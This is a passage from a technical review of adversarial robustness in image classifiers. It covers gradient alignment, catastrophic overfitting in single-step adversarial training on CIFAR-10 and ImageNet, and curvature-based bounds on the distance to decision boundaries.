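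Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also measured the cosine between the loss gradient and the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue. It averaged 0.43 before adversarial training and 0.90 after, compared with 1 in the affine example. If the two-class formula is a fair guide to ten classes, the original network's most curved direction lay mostly within the level surface of $F$, so at least part of the drop probably reflects flatter level surfaces. This agrees with the flatter boundaries that Paiton and colleagues measured. In the adversarially trained network, the largest eigenvalue mostly measures the loss's curvature along its own gradient, so it provides little information about the boundary's curvature.

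Qin and colleagues varied the number of attack steps used in adversarial training. They trained WideResNet-28-10 networks on CIFAR-10 with perturbations of up to 8/255, measured $\gamma$ on the training images, and tested the networks with a strong attack that targets every incorrect class.

| Attack steps in training | Largest first-order error, order of magnitude | Accuracy, unperturbed | Accuracy, strong attack |
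|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 84.4% | 0.0% |
| 2 | 10 | 83.7% | 0.0% |
| 4 | 0.1 | 87.7% | 45.9% |
| 8 | 0.1 | 87.2% | 46.0% |
| 16 | 0.1 | 86.8% | 46.1% |

This comparison does not include a normally trained network. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024) includes one for ImageNet, using a Swin Transformer (a type of vision transformer) and a linearity error averaged over random perturbations. Over 10,000 validation images, the error was about a hundred times smaller after adversarial training than after normal training. Random perturbations are a mild test of linearity, though. On ResNet-18, Andriushchenko and Flammarion found much larger first-order errors for single-step adversarial perturbations than for random ones, whether the network was trained normally or adversarially.

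*Efficiently Training Low-Curvature Neural Networks* (2022) reports that gradient and Hessian norms differ between training and test images, but that a curvature measure that ignores the gradient's scale does not differ. Dividing the largest eigenvalue of the loss Hessian by the gradient's norm still doesn't fully remove the effect of scale. In the affine example, this ratio is $p\|w\|_2$, which rises from 17.6 to 200 when the scores are multiplied by 10.

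A linear loss can be steep or shallow, so these results need not contradict the 2014 argument by Goodfellow and colleagues that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear. They described a steep loss, where many small changes to pixel values add up to a large increase in the loss. Adversarial training has to make the loss shallow along the worst perturbation, which is harder when the loss bends upwards within the allowed region.

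### Catastrophic overfitting

The networks in the table trained with one or two attack steps have no robustness. Training with so few steps often works at first and then fails suddenly, which researchers call catastrophic overfitting. *SORA* (2026) describes it as more common with single-step training, although it can also occur with multi-step training.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion tracked a ResNet-18 during single-step adversarial training on CIFAR-10 with perturbations of up to 8/255. Around epoch 23, accuracy under multi-step projected gradient descent fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under the single-step attack jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. Gradient alignment fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within an epoch, so the typical angle between nearby gradients rose from about 18 to 87 degrees. Before the collapse, the multi-step attack's average loss never exceeded the single-step attack's by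 more than 5%. Training with ten attack steps lowered the alignment gradually.

Single-step training starts well because gradients are already aligned in an untrained network. The ResNet-18's gradient alignment began at 0.85. Andriushchenko and Flammarion prove that alignment is at least 0.5 for a one-layer convolutional network with random weights, in the limit of many filters and image patches.

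They also reproduced the collapse in a network with one convolutional layer of four filters. One filter had become an edge detector, which amplifies pixel noise. A small random perturbation therefore switched many of the network's units on or off and changed the gradient. Setting that filter to zero raised alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. In deep networks, they couldn't trace the collapse to particular filters.

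Starting the single-step attack from a random point delays the collapse. Andriushchenko and Flammarion argue that this works by making the training perturbations shorter, since the first-order approximation is better over short distances. Earlier researchers thought it worked by making the perturbations more varied. With early stopping, robust accuracy was 36.4% for the plain single step of 8/255, 45.6% with a random start, and 45.4% with no randomness but a step of 7/255, which matches the average length of the random-start perturbations. Variety also made no difference to ten-step training, where forcing every pixel change to $+\varepsilon$ or $-\varepsilon$ left robust accuracy at about 50%.

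Whether training collapses depends on more than the number of steps and the perturbation size. With two-step training at 8/255, Qin and colleagues got 0% robust accuracy, while Andriushchenko and Flammarion got 48.4%, which they attribute to their learning-rate schedule and their choice of attack updates and step size. In their ImageNet experiment at 6/255, which they didn't repeat with different random seeds, single-step training collapsed with a random start but not without one, the reverse of the CIFAR-10 pattern.

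### What happens first

In measurements taken once per epoch, alignment and robustness fall together. In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, Pan (2026) saved a ResNet-18's weights every 100 batches during single-step training on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Between two consecutive checkpoints, accuracy under a ten-step attack fell from 44% to 11%, while accuracy on unperturbed images rose from 73% to 80%. The cosine between the training attack's direction and that of projected gradient descent fell from 0.82 to 0.00.

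In three runs with measurements every 50 batches, the cosine fell from 0.79 to 0.32 over 200 to 300 batches, and robust accuracy dropped only afterward. Andriushchenko and Flammarion had found that this cosine and gradient alignment are very highly correlated, so local linearity most likely breaks down before robust accuracy collapses.

Gradient alignment was designed as both a measure and a training penalty. Single-step training that kept alignment high did not collapse on CIFAR-10, even at 32/255. This suggests that the drop in alignment is a necessary step in the collapse rather than a side effect, but it does not explain why alignment drops.

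*Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) traces the collapse to abnormal adversarial examples, whose loss falls when the single-step attack should have raised it. A few of them appear before the collapse. Under the first-order approximation, the attack raises the loss by $\varepsilon\|\nabla L\|_1$, so if the loss falls instead, the approximation error is larger than the entire predicted increase. Local linearity has therefore already broken down around these examples.

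Pan looks for the cause of the collapse in the weights. The training loss varied by at most 7.5% along a straight line from a running average of the weights to the current weights. After the collapse, robust accuracy fell by 69–77% along the same line. Minimizing the training loss therefore does little to move the weights back to the robust ones. This explains why the collapse persists better than it explains why it starts. Pan's theoretical argument for averaging the weights assumes that they drift in no preferred direction, but Pan says this assumption fails for plain single-step training, the method used in these measurements.

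The collapse also happens earlier for some images than for others. Of the validation images that were robust at first, 16% lost their robustness at least 100 batches before the median image. These early images had a median logit difference of 1.02 at the start, compared with 1.62 for the others. Images lost their robustness in a similar order in a second training run, with a rank correlation of 0.48, so the order depends partly on the images.

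Other accounts concern what the network learns. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the collapse to a backdoor attack, in which a network learns to respond to a trigger pattern hidden in its training images. The single-step perturbation would be the trigger, which would explain why accuracy under the single-step attack rises so much. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) finds that the network almost completely forgets features shared between classes. But it compares only three points in training (epoch 10, the best checkpoint and after the collapse), which are too few to show whether the forgetting starts before the collapse.

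*Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) measures how strongly the gradient is concentrated in a few pixel values and calls the fundamental mechanism elusive. These accounts are compatible, since a network that learns to recognize the training perturbation could also forget other features and lose local linearity. Measuring these quantities every few batches in the same runs would show the order in which they change.

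### From loss to distance

The first-order error gives a condition for the boundary to be far away. By the definition of $\gamma$, every perturbation in the ball satisfies

$$L(x+\delta) \le L(x) + |\delta \cdot \nabla L(x)| + \gamma(\varepsilon, x).$$

In the maximum norm, the middle term is at most $\varepsilon\|\nabla L\|_1$. If the right side stays below $\log 2 \approx 0.69$, the correct class has more than half the probability throughout the ball, so the boundary is more than $\varepsilon$ away. For example, a loss of 0.1, a slope term of 0.3 and an error $\gamma$ of 0.1 add up to 0.5, which is below the threshold. With an error of 10, the right side is far above the threshold, and the inequality can't show that the ball is free of boundaries. Even a small $\gamma$ gives only an estimate, because the search may have missed the largest error.

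Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues derive bounds on the distance from derivatives at the image alone. They consider two classes and assume that the loss is exactly quadratic near the image. Let $g$ be the gradient, $\nu$ the largest eigenvalue of $\nabla^2 L$, assumed positive, $u$ its unit eigenvector, and $c$ the amount by which the loss must rise to reach the boundary. Then

$$\frac{\|g\|_2}{\nu}\Big(\sqrt{1 + \tfrac{2\nu c}{\|g\|_2^2}} - 1\Big) \;\le\; \Delta \;\le\; \frac{|g \cdot u|}{\nu}\Big(\sqrt{1 + \tfrac{2\nu c}{(g\cdot u)^2}} - 1\Big).$$

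If the gradient and $c$ stay the same, both bounds shrink as $\nu$ grows. In the affine example, $g$ and $u$ are parallel, so the bounds coincide at 0.117. The true distance is 0.1, which is below the supposed lower bound because the loss bends more sharply on the way to the boundary. Multiplying all scores by 10 raises the formula's result to about 130, although the true distance is still 0.1.

*Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) uses similar bounds to argue that keeping the largest eigenvalue small makes a network more robust. The argument assumes that the loss and gradient stay comparable, which is not true of a very confident network. *Input Hessian Regularization of Neural Networks* (2020) instead relates robustness to the largest Hessian norm in a ball around the image. This accounts for curvature that begins farther from the image, but it is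 much harder to compute.

Local linearity is more useful for judging attacks. If gradients stay aligned all the way to the boundary, a few gradient steps should find a nearly shortest perturbation, so the measured distance should be close to the true one. When alignment is low, a weak attack may overestimate the distance. After the collapse in Pan's runs, accuracy under a three-step attack rose to 86% while the ten-step attack broke the network.

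Strong attacks are still necessary when alignment is high. Qin and colleagues adversarially trained a WideResNet-40-8 with 15 attack steps and measured 55.3% robust accuracy when the attack targeted only the highest-scoring incorrect class, but 49.8% when it tried every incorrect class. In one of Pan's runs with a different single-step method, the cosine between attack directions was still 0.85 at the end of training, and 59% of validation images withstood a ten-step attack. On the test images, however, accuracy was 26% under a 50-step attack and 8% under AutoAttack. Pan attributes this to the network having memorized the validation distribution, which is puzzling because the validation images were held out of training.
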